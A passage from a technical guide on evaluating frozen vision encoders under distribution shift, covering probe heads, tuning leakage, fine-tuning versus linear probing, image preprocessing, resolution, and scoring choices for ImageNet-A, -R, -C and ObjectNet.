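DINOv2's protocol tunes which features the classifier receives. Oquab and colleagues try the output of one layer or four, with or without the average of the patch tokens, and combine these four options with 13 learning rates. They report whichever of the 52 resulting heads does best on the validation images. In their largest model, the class token has 1,536 numbers, so a head that uses four layers receives at least 6,144. Two encoders in their tables may therefore have heads of quite different sizes, even though both went through the same search.

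Averaging the patch tokens gives every patch equal weight. If a teapot covers 5% of a kitchen photograph, it contributes roughly 5% of the average, so pooling may reduce accuracy more on cluttered sets than on ordinary ImageNet. Adding features from earlier layers gives the head more information about colour, edges and texture, which could help on photographs but reduce accuracy on drawings. Neither effect is certain, since the head can learn to ignore unhelpful features.

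Siméoni and colleagues fitted a separate linear head on every layer of their largest model and found that accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and on ObjectNet rises smoothly toward the last layer. The last layer is therefore a safe default, at least for this encoder and these datasets.

Leaving out layer normalisation can ruin a probe. In the largest DINOv3 model, a few features have enormous values that stay nearly the same for every image. If one of them is always 100, its weight acts like an additional offset b, except that each update moves the score 10,000 times as far. A learning rate low enough to keep that weight stable leaves most of the head barely trained. The model's final layer normalisation has learned to shrink these features, so Siméoni and colleagues recommend applying it. For earlier layers they prefer batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its own mean and variance.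 They also found that some other encoders did badly with the final normalisation in a test of 3D matching, so it's worth trying the probe with and without it on validation images.

### Linear, attentive, k-NN or zero-shot

A *k-NN classifier* needs no training. It compares the test image's features with those of all the training photographs, finds the *k* most similar photographs and takes a vote among their labels. It can't learn to ignore irrelevant features, so it does badly when only a few small features contain the class information.

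An *attentive probe* is more flexible than a linear one. It learns a query vector, uses it to give each patch token a weight, and classifies the weighted average. Unlike simple pooling, it can give most of the weight to patches showing a teapot and little to those showing the kitchen around it.

The figures below are ordinary ImageNet accuracies for frozen encoders. The k-NN comparisons come from Oquab and colleagues, and the attentive ones come from Lowe and colleagues, whose method is Bootleg.

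| Frozen encoder | k-NN | Linear | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, huge | 49.4% | 76.6% | – |
| DINO, small | 78.6% | 79.2% | – |
| iBOT, large | 72.9% | 82.3% | – |
| DINOv2, largest | 83.5% | 86.5% | – |
| MAE, small | – | 49.8% | 66.4% |
| Bootleg, large | – | 79.1% | 80.6% |
| CAPI, large | – | 77.6% | 83.2% |
| DINOv2, large | – | 85.4% | 85.9% |

The choice of head can reverse the ranking of two encoders. DINO beats iBOT by almost 6 points with k-NN but loses by 3 with a linear head. CAPI is behind Bootleg with a linear head but ahead with an attentive one. The choice of head can also change decisions about pretraining. When Oquab and colleagues added two stabilising techniques to iBOT's recipe, k-NN accuracy rose by 0.9 points but linear accuracy fell by 1.2.

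These differences are largest for encoders such as MAE, which learns by reconstructing missing parts of images. DINOv2 gains only half a point from the attentive head, so a linear head could already use its class information easily. These results all come from ordinary images. An attentive probe learns from ImageNet photographs which parts of an image to focus on, and under distribution shift this could help it ignore clutter or make it rely on a misleading background.

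One can also compare accuracies under distribution shift for *zero-shot classifiers*. These are available for encoders such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained together with a text encoder. Each row of W is the text encoder's vector for a phrase containing the class name, so the head is never trained on ImageNet photographs. Hwang and colleagues report zero-shot accuracies for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) fitted a linear probe on a CLIP encoder of the same design and also fine-tuned the encoder.

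| Test set | Zero-shot head | Linear probe | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 64.4% | 79.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 57.8% | 69.7% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 73.5% | 70.6% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 44.3% | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 44.4% | 45.7% | 27.8% |

A different team produced the zero-shot column, and its class phrases and scoring may have affected the results. Gaps of two or three points therefore mean little, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Fitting the head on photographs added 15 points on ordinary images and 12 on ImageNetV2, but hardly changed accuracy on the other three sets.

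The choice of classifier also affects how robust the encoder appears. Accuracy drops by 20 points from photographs to sketches with the zero-shot head and by 33 points with the linear probe, even though the probe classifies slightly more sketches correctly.

A linear probe on the class token is the best default for comparing encoders, mainly because most published results use one. A k-NN result is a useful addition because it has almost nothing to tune. If an attentive head changes the ranking of the encoders, the paper should report both the linear-probe and attentive-head results.

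### Choosing one head out of thirty

Tuning on the validation images inflates the ordinary accuracy only a little. If 30 heads were all truly 88% accurate and made independent errors on the 50,000 images, the best score would be about 0.3 points too high. Real heads on one encoder share most of their errors, so the actual inflation is smaller. Of the two extra checks in the Meta papers, ImageNet-ReaL reuses the validation photographs, so only ImageNetV2 avoids this inflation entirely.

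Choosing settings on a held-out part of the training set easily avoids the problem. For video, Siméoni and colleagues train on 90% of the training clips, tune on the other 10% and keep the validation clips for the final score. Doing the same for ImageNet would keep the images used to measure ordinary accuracy out of tuning, which matters if that accuracy is later the baseline for judging shifted accuracy.

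Choosing settings on a shifted set does more damage, because the set's labels then inform training. When Kumar and colleagues picked learning rates and stopping points by shifted accuracy in a side experiment, average accuracy over ten shifted sets rose from 66.2% to 67.1% for linear probes and from 59.3% to 61.3% for fine-tuning. The 0.9-point gain for linear probes is enough to reorder encoders with similar scores. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, a Google encoder trained on captioned images, differ by only 0.5 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.4 on ObjectNet.

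The same leak occurs when a researcher looks at the sketch results, switches from the class token to pooled patches and reports the better number. Researchers should therefore also choose the features and head before computing any scores on shifted data.

Even a clean selection leaves some arbitrariness. Several of the 30 heads may have almost the same validation accuracy and still behave differently under shift. A simplified calculation shows why. With a squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, the weight along one direction of feature space covers this fraction of the distance to its best value in T updates:

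1 − (1 − ηv)^T

Here η is the learning rate and v is the average squared size of the training features along that direction. With T = 12,500, heads trained at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.1 both cover essentially all of the distance along a strong direction with v = 1. Along a weak direction with v = 0.001, the head trained at 0.001 covers about 1% of the distance and the one trained at 0.1 covers about 71%.

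On ordinary photographs the weak direction barely affects the scores, so the two heads have nearly the same validation accuracy. But if the direction responds to pencil hatching, it will be strong in sketches, and the heads' predictions on them will differ. One head may classify a handful more validation photographs correctly, and that small difference decides which sketch score gets published.

Random seeds have a similar effect. They determine the initial weights, the order of the photographs and the crops. Kumar and colleagues tested a linear probe on a dataset with 30 broad groups, such as fruit and insects, where the shifted images show different subtypes. Over three runs, the 90% confidence interval was ±0.2 points on ordinary images and ±1.3 on the shifted ones. Kumar and colleagues ran each ImageNet setting only once, and Siméoni and colleagues give a single figure per encoder and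 test set, so their tables don't show how much the ImageNet scores would vary across seeds.

Papers should report this spread. A reasonable practice is to take every head within 0.2 points of the best validation accuracy, test them all on the shifted sets, and report the lowest and highest results alongside the selected head's. This needs no further encoder passes, since all the heads use the same features. Running three to five seeds takes more compute, because new crops require new passes over the training photographs. If two encoders' ranges overlap, the results don't show which is more robust.

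### Why fine-tuning can do worse

Researchers had long known that fine-tuning usually beats a linear probe on ordinary test images, and most also fine-tuned when the test images were shifted. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten shifts. These included four ImageNet sets, satellite images from continents not used in training, and a test in which a classifier trained on sketches had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings. They used CLIP for ImageNet and several pretrained ResNet-50 networks for the other shifts, and chose all settings on unshifted images. A third method, LP-FT, fits a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network starting from that head.

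| Method | Average, unshifted images | Average, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. It lost on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which were both designed to reproduce the original test set. Its largest leads on the ImageNet shifts were 18 points, on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

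Their explanation is that fine-tuning distorts the pretrained features, which a tiny model can show. Suppose the encoder computes one feature, z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1 after pretraining. The head predicts vz, and the correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂, so v = 2 solves the task without any change to the feature. Suppose also that x₂ = 0 in every training input.

- A linear probe changes only v, finds v = 2 and is right on all inputs, including those with x₂ ≠ 0.
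- Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together, while b₂ gets no gradient because x₂ is always 0. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, and training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Their product is 2, so the training inputs come out right. For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the model predicts 1.25 instead of 2.
- LP-FT starts fine-tuning at v = 2. The loss is already zero, so nothing changes and the model stays right everywhere.

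Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. If the pretrained features are perfect and the shifted data include directions missing from the training data, the probe reaches zero error on the shifted data, but the fine-tuned network has some error throughout training, so stopping early can't eliminate it. Consistent with this, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% in the side experiment on leakage, even with stopping points chosen on the shifted images.

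The evidence from real networks for this mechanism is weaker than the accuracy results. The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of training-like images more than those of shifted images. In an animal-recognition task, fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 and 0.0167 respectively, a small difference in the predicted direction. LP-FT moved both by about a twentieth as much, which fits the theory better.

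The result also depends on good pretrained features, which Kumar and colleagues suggest may come from pretraining data that already cover both kinds of image. With a weaker encoder, fine-tuning could be more accurate than a classifier on frozen features under shift as well.

### ImageNet-RIB and small training sets

Hwang and colleagues later asked how much robustness survives when someone adapts a model to a small, unusual dataset. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight shifted ImageNet sets. They train on one, measure the change in accuracy on the other seven, and repeat this until each set has served for training. The final score is the average change. (This includes training on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet, which their makers intended only for testing.) Here are the results for one architecture, ViT-B/16, in percentage points:

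| Pretraining images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, with AugReg | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-21k, with AugReg | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| OpenAI's 400 million | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| LAION-2B, two billion | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

The linear probe again preserved robustness far better than fine-tuning for the web-trained models, but LP-FT hardly helped them. This is hard to explain with the distortion theory, which attributes fine-tuning's loss of robustness to a poor starting head. All these models had already been trained on ImageNet-1k before the experiment, so they started with a good head.

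The training recipe explains most of the collapse. With a different optimiser, AdamW, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the loss for the LAION-2B model shrank from 38.1 points to 4.8. The two web-trained models were still the least robust of the ViT-B/16 group.

Missing classes could be another cause, since some of the training sets cover only 200 of the 1,000 classes. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mai and colleagues, who found that accuracy on absent classes falls mostly because their scores become miscalibrated, while the features stay usable. But the LAION-2B model also lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R after fine-tuning on the 50,000 ordinary validation images, which cover every class. The size of the training set seems to matter more. In further tests with a LAION-2B model, accuracy fell further as Hwang and colleagues reduced the number of ImageNet training photographs.

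Linear probes weren't always safer than fine-tuning. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k, adapting only the head lowered scores on the other sets by 11.2 points, while fine-tuning lowered them by 5.2. The frozen score therefore isn't a substitute for measuring the robustness of an adapted model, and anyone who adapts an encoder has to test it on the shifted sets again.

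## Resizing, cropping and input resolution

A frozen encoder usually takes a square image of a fixed size, such as 224 × 224 pixels, but test photographs come in many shapes and sizes, so evaluation code resizes and crops every image. Papers rarely describe this step in more than a sentence, but it determines how much of the photograph the encoder receives and how large the object appears.

### From photograph to square

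The usual transform, which Mitrovic and colleagues use, shrinks the image until its short side is 256 pixels and then cuts out the central 224 × 224 square. A 500 × 375 photograph, a common size in ImageNet, becomes 341 × 256. The central square covers

224² / (341.3 × 256) = 0.57

or 57% of the photograph. An alternative is to shrink the short side to 224 directly and crop only the long side, which keeps 75%. The price is that every object comes out an eighth smaller.

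Lowe and colleagues describe the first step as resizing to 256 × 256, as does Knights (2026) in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, a study that trained a vision transformer to attend to the parts of an image that people look at. Taken literally, this squeezes a rectangular photograph into a square before the crop. But many people write "256 × 256" when they mean resizing the short side to 256, so only the code can show which resize was used.

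| Transform, for a 500 × 375 photograph | Area kept | Size of an object that was 100 × 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Short side to 256, crop to 224 | 57% | 68 × 68 |
| Short side to 224, crop to 224 | 75% | 60 × 60 |
| Both sides to 256, crop to 224 | 77% | 51 × 68 |
| Both sides to 224, no crop | 100% | 45 × 60 |

The choice between cropping and squeezing matters more for elongated images. The usual transform keeps 38% of the area of a 300 × 600 drawing of a standing giraffe and may cut off the head. Squeezing keeps the whole giraffe but halves its height relative to its width. If an encoder fails on the cropped version, the reason may be that the crop removed too much of the giraffe.

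The usual transform is a sensible default for a 224-pixel encoder because many published results use it. Developers sometimes specify a different one for their own encoder, in which case it's worth testing with both.

After cropping, the code *normalises* the colours by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. These constants must match the ones used in the encoder's pretraining. Mitrovic and colleagues use the ImageNet values, with standard deviations of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The transformer that Knights tested requires 0.5 for both constants. Using the ImageNet values instead would more than double the contrast of its input images.

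### Interpolation and rounding

Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones. *Bilinear* interpolation uses the two nearest pixels along each axis, while *bicubic* uses four and keeps edges sharper. *Antialiasing* widens the filter when an image shrinks a lot, so that every original pixel contributes to the result. Without it, fine stripes can turn into coarse patterns that weren't in the photograph.

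The Python imaging library Pillow antialiases when it shrinks an image, but the bilinear and bicubic modes of OpenCV, another common library, don't. If a phone photograph's short side shrinks from 2,250 pixels to 256, each new pixel replaces about 77 old ones, and bilinear interpolation without antialiasing reads only four of them. The effect is much smaller for a 500 × 375 photograph. Changing libraries could therefore alter accuracy on ObjectNet, which has large photographs, while leaving in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged.

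Pretraining recipes also differ in their interpolation method. MAE and Bootleg were pretrained on bicubically resized images and I-JEPA on bilinearly resized ones, but Lowe and colleagues trained the heads for all three on bicubic images in their comparison. This small mismatch affects only I-JEPA and probably lowers its performance slightly, if at all.

The position of a centre crop can depend on how the code rounds. Cropping a width of 341 pixels to 224 removes 117, an odd number, so the crop starts at pixel 58 or 59. Results from Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that such small shifts can matter. Alongside ImageNet-C, they built ImageNet-P, which has sequences of more than 30 nearly identical frames. In one type of sequence, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. They measured the *flip probability*, the proportion of pairs of consecutive frames in which the predicted class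 changes, and found the networks of 2019 surprisingly unstable.

Shifting the crop by one pixel can change many individual predictions but hardly affect total accuracy, because some predictions become correct while others become wrong. A difference of a few hundredths of a point is therefore no cause for concern when reproducing a published score, but two models should be compared image by image only on identical crops.

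### Objects look larger in training

Heads usually learn from random crops, which enlarge objects. In 2019, Hugo Touvron and colleagues showed that the resulting mismatch between training and test images lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel crops got 77.0% on ordinary ImageNet images at 224 pixels and 78.4% at 288, because the larger test images brought objects closer to their size in training.

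The mismatch is easy to estimate. Suppose a random crop covers a fraction *a* of the photograph's area, with *a* drawn evenly between a₀ and 1. Resizing that crop to 224 pixels magnifies objects in a 500 × 375 photograph by 0.517/√a, and on average by

0.517 × 2 / (1 + √a₀)

Mitrovic and colleagues pretrain with the common setting a₀ = 0.08, which gives an average magnification of 0.81. The usual test transform has a magnification of 0.68, so objects are about 18% larger in training than in testing. If the test code instead resizes the short side to 224, which keeps more of the photograph, objects are 35% larger in training.

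Lowe and colleagues train their heads with a₀ = 0.3, which gives an average magnification of 0.67. This is almost the same as in their test transform, if that transform preserves the photograph's shape. Two papers can therefore use the same test transform but have quite different mismatches between training and test magnification. With a frozen encoder, the head's training crops are only one source of mismatch, because pretraining also adapted the encoder to certain object sizes.

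Touvron and colleagues corrected the mismatch between training and test resolution by briefly fine-tuning the last layers at the test resolution. With a frozen encoder, the equivalent is to train the head at the test resolution. If the head were trained on features from 224-pixel images and tested at 448 pixels, the results would reflect both the resolution mismatch and the distribution shift.

### ImageNet-C files are already cropped

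The images in the standard edition of ImageNet-C are already cropped to 224 × 224 pixels. The code that Hendrycks and Dietterich released shrinks each validation photograph's short side to 256 pixels, takes the central square, applies the corruption and saves the result as a JPEG at quality 85. Their paper describes the JPEG step and lists a separate edition for Inception networks, which take larger inputs. The cropping is easy to miss, but printing one image's dimensions is enough to check.

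A 224-pixel encoder therefore needs no resizing or cropping here. If a script applies the usual transform to every test set, it enlarges the stored image to 256 pixels and crops the edges a second time. The encoder then receives 77% of the stored area, or 44% of an original 500 × 375 photograph. The ordinary validation images go through the transform once and keep 57% of the photograph, so the corrupted version shows less of the scene than the clean one.

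Besides the lost edges, the mistaken second resize makes the noise corruptions weaker and the blur corruptions stronger relative to the image. For noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, with standard deviation σ, bilinear interpolation at a fraction *t* of the way between two pixels multiplies the variance by (1 − t)² + t², which averages 2/3 over all positions. Interpolating in both directions multiplies the variance by 4/9, and σ by 2/3. Bicubic interpolation reduces σ to about 81% of its original value. The resize also makes blur 14% wider.

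A second resize may have affected an early result on frozen features. In the ReLIC paper, Mitrovic and colleagues describe a single test transform for both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which includes the resize to 256 pixels. Their figures for the standard classifier match those Hendrycks and Dietterich published for a ResNet-50. If Mitrovic and colleagues ran the released ImageNet-C files through that transform, their encoder and the standard classifier received different images. ReLIC's relative error was lower than the classifier's on Gaussian noise (67.8 against 80) and higher on motion blur (92.7 against 78), as one would expect from a second resize. Different pretraining could produce the same pattern, so attributing it to the transform would require rerunning the test. Even so, their nearly equal overall scores are only weak evidence that the two encoders were equally robust.

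For encoders with larger inputs, the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy includes the effect of lower resolution. ImageNet-C files are 224 × 224, so the code has to enlarge them by a factor of 2.3 to fill a 512 × 512 input, which adds no detail. A clean 500 × 375 photograph also has to be enlarged, but its central square starts with 375 × 375 pixels.

Enlarging a noisy image also changes how many independently noisy pixels each vision transformer patch covers. At an input size of 224, a 16-pixel patch covers 256 of them. After enlargement to 512, it covers only 7 × 7 = 49 of the original pixels, so there's less averaging within each patch, although the transformer has more patches to combine. Whether this helps or hurts probably depends on the encoder.

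A control that needs little extra computation separates the effect of the corruption from that of the image preparation. The researcher crops the clean validation photographs to 224 pixels, saves them at JPEG quality 85 and enlarges them in the same way as the corrupted files. The difference between accuracy on these copies and accuracy on ImageNet-C then reflects the corruption. The difference between accuracy on the copies and accuracy on the normally processed photographs shows how much the low resolution, the crop and the JPEG compression together reduce accuracy.

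### Corrupting photographs before shrinking them

Some researchers generate the corruptions themselves, which avoids the JPEG step and a very large download. Knights applied all 15 corruptions at severity 5 to 5,000 validation images in memory, then resized and cropped them. Knights justified this order as methodologically correct because the corruption software takes unnormalised colour values as input. That requires corrupting the images before normalisation, but not before resizing.

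The order matters because the severity settings are in pixels. In the ImageNet-C code, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.38 at severity 5 and 0.26 at severity 4. Shrinking a 500 × 375 photograph to 256 × 256 merges about 2.9 pixels into one. Simple averaging then reduces the noise to 0.38/√2.9, or about 0.22, which is weaker than severity 4. For a 3,000 × 2,250 photograph of the same scene, the result would be 0.04, half the level of severity 1. (These figures ignore the clipping of values below black or above white.)

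Resizing also shrinks the radius of defocus blur at severity 5 from 10 pixels to between 5 and 7, close to the 6 pixels of severity 3. Changes in brightness and contrast keep their full strength. Corrupting images before resizing them therefore changes the relative difficulty of the 15 corruptions and makes severity depend on the size of the original file.

The following table compares the routes for a 500 × 375 photograph with Gaussian noise at severity 5. The noise figures are standard deviations.

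| Route | Area of the photograph kept | Noise that reaches the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Released file, used as it is | 57% | 0.38 |
| Released file, resized to 256 and cropped again | 44% | 0.25 (bilinear) or 0.31 (bicubic) |
| Released file, enlarged to 448 or 512 | 57% | About 0.25 or 0.31, in grains twice as wide |
| Corrupted at full size, both sides to 256, cropped | 77% | About 0.22 |

None of this undermines the comparison in Knights, because the original transformer and the version trained on human gaze received the same corrupted images. The data favoured equal accuracy over unequal accuracy by a factor of about 243. But the accuracies aren't comparable with published ImageNet-C scores.

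Anyone who has to generate the corruptions should resize and crop first, then corrupt, then normalise. This comes close to the original set at 224 pixels but not at 512, because a 10-pixel blur is much milder on a larger image. The blur radius would have to grow with the image, and the result would still be a new test set that needs its own baseline scores.

### Equal pixels or equal patches

A vision transformer with patch size P computes (R/P)² patch tokens for an R × R image. At 224 pixels, a patch size of 14 gives 256 tokens, about 30% more than the 196 given by a patch size of 16. Lowe and colleagues point out this difference when they list DINOv2, which uses 14-pixel patches, beside their own encoders, which use 16-pixel patches.

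Siméoni and colleagues match the number of patch tokens instead. They use 448-pixel inputs for encoders with 14-pixel patches and 512-pixel inputs for those with 16-pixel patches. Both combinations produce a 32 × 32 grid, or 1,024 patch tokens.

Matching the number of tokens roughly equalises how finely the encoders divide up the scene, but it gives the encoder with 16-pixel patches 30% more pixels. For typical ImageNet photographs the extra pixels add little, because the central square is only 375 × 375 pixels and both inputs are enlargements of it. On the larger photographs in ObjectNet, the 512-pixel input does contain more detail. Matching pixels instead would give the other encoder more tokens, so a paper has to choose which to match and state its choice.

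The higher resolution takes a lot more compute. It increases the number of tokens from 196 to 1,024, or about 5 times as many, and gives the transformer's attention layers about 27 times as many pairs of tokens to compare. This matters especially for ImageNet-C because it's so large.

Encoders also differ in how well they handle image sizes they weren't trained on. A transformer needs the position of each patch, and many encoders learn or store a position vector for every place in the pretraining grid. For any other grid, the software has to interpolate these vectors. Oquab and colleagues pretrained DINOv2 mostly on crops of 224 and 98 pixels but increased the resolution to 518 for a short final phase, so 448 pixels is fairly close to a size it was trained on. DINOv3 also had a final high-resolution phase. An encoder trained only at 224 pixels may do badly with 1,024 tokens even if its features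 are excellent at its usual size.

A comparison that matches token counts favours encoders that can handle larger inputs. This is reasonable for users who plan to run them at those input sizes. For everyone else, the table should also include each encoder's result at its main pretraining resolution.

### How much did resolution help DINOv2?

Meta researchers ran this test on the largest DINOv2 model in two papers, at different resolutions. Oquab and colleagues used 224 pixels, and Siméoni and colleagues used 448 for their comparison with DINOv3.

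| Test set | First test, 224 pixels | Later test, 448 pixels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 75.9% | 81.7% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 78.8% | 81.1% | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy | 62.5% | 65.4% | +2.9 |
| ImageNet-C, mean corruption error (lower is better) | 28.2 | 24.1 | −4.1 |

The last column doesn't isolate the effect of doubling the resolution, because the heads also differed. The first team's search included heads that used features from several layers, while the second team used only the last layer's class token. The name "DINOv2 ViT-g/14" also doesn't fully identify the weights, because Meta has released the model both with and without *register tokens*, additional vectors that keep the patch tokens cleaner. Meta reports ordinary accuracy of 87.1% with register tokens and 86.5% without them.

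Finer detail in the test images can't explain the improvement on ImageNet-C, because the released files have the same 224 × 224 pixels whatever the input size. The improvement could come from the larger number of patch tokens, the head, or a difference in how the two teams processed the files. On ordinary images, Oquab and colleagues found that increasing the resolution from 224 to 448 pixels raised linear accuracy by just 0.2 points, from 86.5% to 86.7%. Resolution may still matter more on ImageNet-A, where an object can be small or partly hidden, but the table can't show how much of the 5.8 points it accounts for.

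Siméoni and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by plotting DINOv3's accuracy against input resolution before and after its final high-resolution training phase. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy improved slightly and stayed fairly stable across resolutions. On ObjectNet, the phase slightly lowered accuracy at small input sizes and raised it at large ones. Which version scores higher on ObjectNet therefore depends on the input resolution, and testing at only one resolution would not reveal this.

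ObjectNet may be sensitive to input resolution because resolution determines how many patches cover the object. A teapot that spans a fifth of the image's width and height covers about 8 patches of 16 × 16 pixels at an input size of 224, and about 41 at 512. The extra patches help most when the original photograph has enough detail to fill them.

### Zooming in

In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Mohammad Reza Taesiri and colleagues studied the effect of framing by running six networks, from AlexNet to CLIP, on versions of each test image cropped at many positions and zoom levels. For 98.91% of the ordinary ImageNet images, at least one framing led to the right class.

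That figure is an upper limit on what better framing could achieve. The real gain is probably smaller, because finding the successful crop requires knowing the label, and with so many attempts per image a network will sometimes be right by luck. Still, the figure shows that networks often fail on a whole image when they could have recognised the object in part of it.

Taesiri and colleagues also found a strong *centre bias* in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, meaning that the useful part of the image tends to be in the middle, so zooming in on the centre raises accuracy. The usual transform zooms in slightly because it crops the edges, while a transform that keeps the full short side does not. Two papers that crop differently may therefore get different ObjectNet scores from the same encoder.

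A short zoom test can show how much of an encoder's ObjectNet error comes from small objects among clutter. The researcher resizes the short side to 224, 256, 320 and 448 pixels and crops the central 224 × 224 square each time, which keeps 100%, 77%, 49% and 25% of the full central square. If one encoder gains much more than another from zooming, object size partly explains the difference between their scores at the standard framing. As with the head's settings, researchers have to choose the framing for the headline result before looking at any ObjectNet scores.

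Position can also matter because of errors in the pretraining code. Lowe and colleagues report that, because of an error in the I-JEPA code, the encoder being trained never processed the rightmost column or the bottom row of patches, which together make up 14% of the image. Because of a second error, it rarely processed the bottom few rows. At test time, it processes every patch. They don't isolate the effect on accuracy at different positions, but shifting an object around the frame would be a sensible test for such an encoder.

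Each ObjectNet image has a red border, which the code should remove before resizing mixes the red into neighbouring pixels. Sources disagree on whether the border is one or two pixels wide, so it is safer to remove two pixels from every side. At worst, this loses one row or column of real pixels along each edge. The usual transform would crop out the border anyway, but if the short side is resized to the full input size, two of the border's edges remain.

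### Settings to fix and publish

Researchers should fix these settings before looking at any shifted scores, and publish them with the results:

- the input size, patch size and number of patch tokens for each encoder
- the exact resizing rule, including whether it preserves the image's shape, and the size of the central crop
- the interpolation method, the library and its version, and whether antialiasing is on
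- the normalisation constants
- the resolution and random-crop range used to train the head, along with any colour changes (Lowe and colleagues, for instance, vary brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 40%, which overlaps with ImageNet-C)
- for ImageNet-C, whether the images are the released files, and any resizing or cropping applied to them
- for corruptions generated in memory, the software, the severities, the random seed, and the image size at the moment of corruption
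- for ObjectNet, the number of border pixels removed
- the exact name of the released weights, including whether they have register tokens
- how the software adapts position vectors to a new input size

It also helps to publish one processed image from each test set, saved without compression just before normalisation. Anyone repeating the evaluation can subtract their own version from it to spot a wrong crop or a second resize.

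## Computing and combining the scores

The head gives 1,000 scores for each test image. Two researchers with identical scores can report different accuracies, depending on which classes they compare, which answers they accept and how they average the results.

### Highest of 200 or highest of 1,000

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Class restriction* means ignoring the scores for the other 800 before picking the highest. Suppose a head gives the scores below to three drawings of toucans. ImageNet-R includes toucans and flamingos but not hornbills.

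| Drawing | Toucan | Flamingo | Hornbill | Highest of 1,000 | Highest of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 | toucan (right) | toucan (right) |
| 2 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 7.5 | hornbill (wrong) | toucan (right) |
| 3 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.0 | hornbill (wrong) | flamingo (wrong) |

Accuracy is 33% when predictions can be any of the 1,000 classes and 67% when they are restricted to 200 of them. Restricted accuracy is always at least as high, because a correct class that scores higher than all 999 others also scores higher than any 199 of them.

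Evaluations on these sets usually restrict predictions to the classes in the set. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) limits predictions to the 200 classes, as in the original ImageNet-A evaluation, and drops the other scores before the softmax. Dropping them afterward would give the same predictions but different confidences. Code should set the excluded scores to minus infinity, not zero, because a linear probe's scores for the remaining classes can all be negative, and an excluded class would then be predicted.

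A good reason to restrict predictions to the benchmark's classes is that an unrestricted head can answer with an excluded lookalike. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) explains that ImageNet-A's classes were chosen to avoid overlaps and ambiguous labels, and allowing the excluded classes as answers brings back much of that problem. But someone who deploys a 1,000-class classifier usually can't rule out 800 classes in advance, so the unrestricted accuracy is closer to what they will get.

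The difference may be large, judging by published figures. Hendrycks and colleagues report errors equivalent to 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet-R for a standard ResNet-50. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) report 21.5% for a modified ResNet-50 with nearly the same ordinary accuracy in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. They don't state which classes they scored over, and a 1,000-class comparison could explain much of the 15-point gap. But they also used a different network and squeezed images into a square, so this is only indirect evidence. A researcher can measure the effect exactly by scoring the same outputs both ways.

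The clean baseline also needs to be limited to the ImageNet-R classes. When both accuracies are computed over those classes, the standard ResNet-50 drops by 56 points from ordinary photographs to renditions. Using its usual 1,000-class accuracy of 76.1% as the baseline would give a drop of only 40 points.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R also have different class lists. ImageNet-A has 77 classes of living things, while ImageNet-R has about 30 classes for dog breeds alone. If the code applies one set's list to the other, every image whose class isn't on that list counts as wrong. Some papers use even shorter lists. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) scores both sets only on the classes they share with ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracies aren't comparable with those computed over 200 classes, because fewer wrong answers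 are possible.

### ObjectNet's many-to-one labels

ObjectNet has its own class names, and some of the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet correspond to several ImageNet classes. For instance, a photograph labeled "bicycle" in ObjectNet might match either "mountain bike" or "tandem bicycle" in ImageNet.

Knights counts a prediction as correct if the highest-scoring class is any of the valid matches. An alternative is to add the probabilities of the matching classes before picking the highest. Suppose that for an image of a bicycle, the head gives "mountain bike" 30%, "tandem bicycle" 25% and "unicycle" 40%. The highest class is "unicycle", which is wrong, but the two bicycle classes together have 55%, so "bicycle" wins. Adding probabilities is reasonable if the aim is to recognise bicycles in general, but it's a different score and needs a different name.

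Which classes to compare is a separate choice here too. The code can use all 1,000 ImageNet classes or only those that match one of the 113 ObjectNet classes. A paper should report this choice and publish its mapping file.

### Mean corruption error

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to prevent the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, so they divided a model's errors by AlexNet's. Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate for corruption c at severity s, and A(s, c) be AlexNet's. The corruption error is

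CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of CE over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100.

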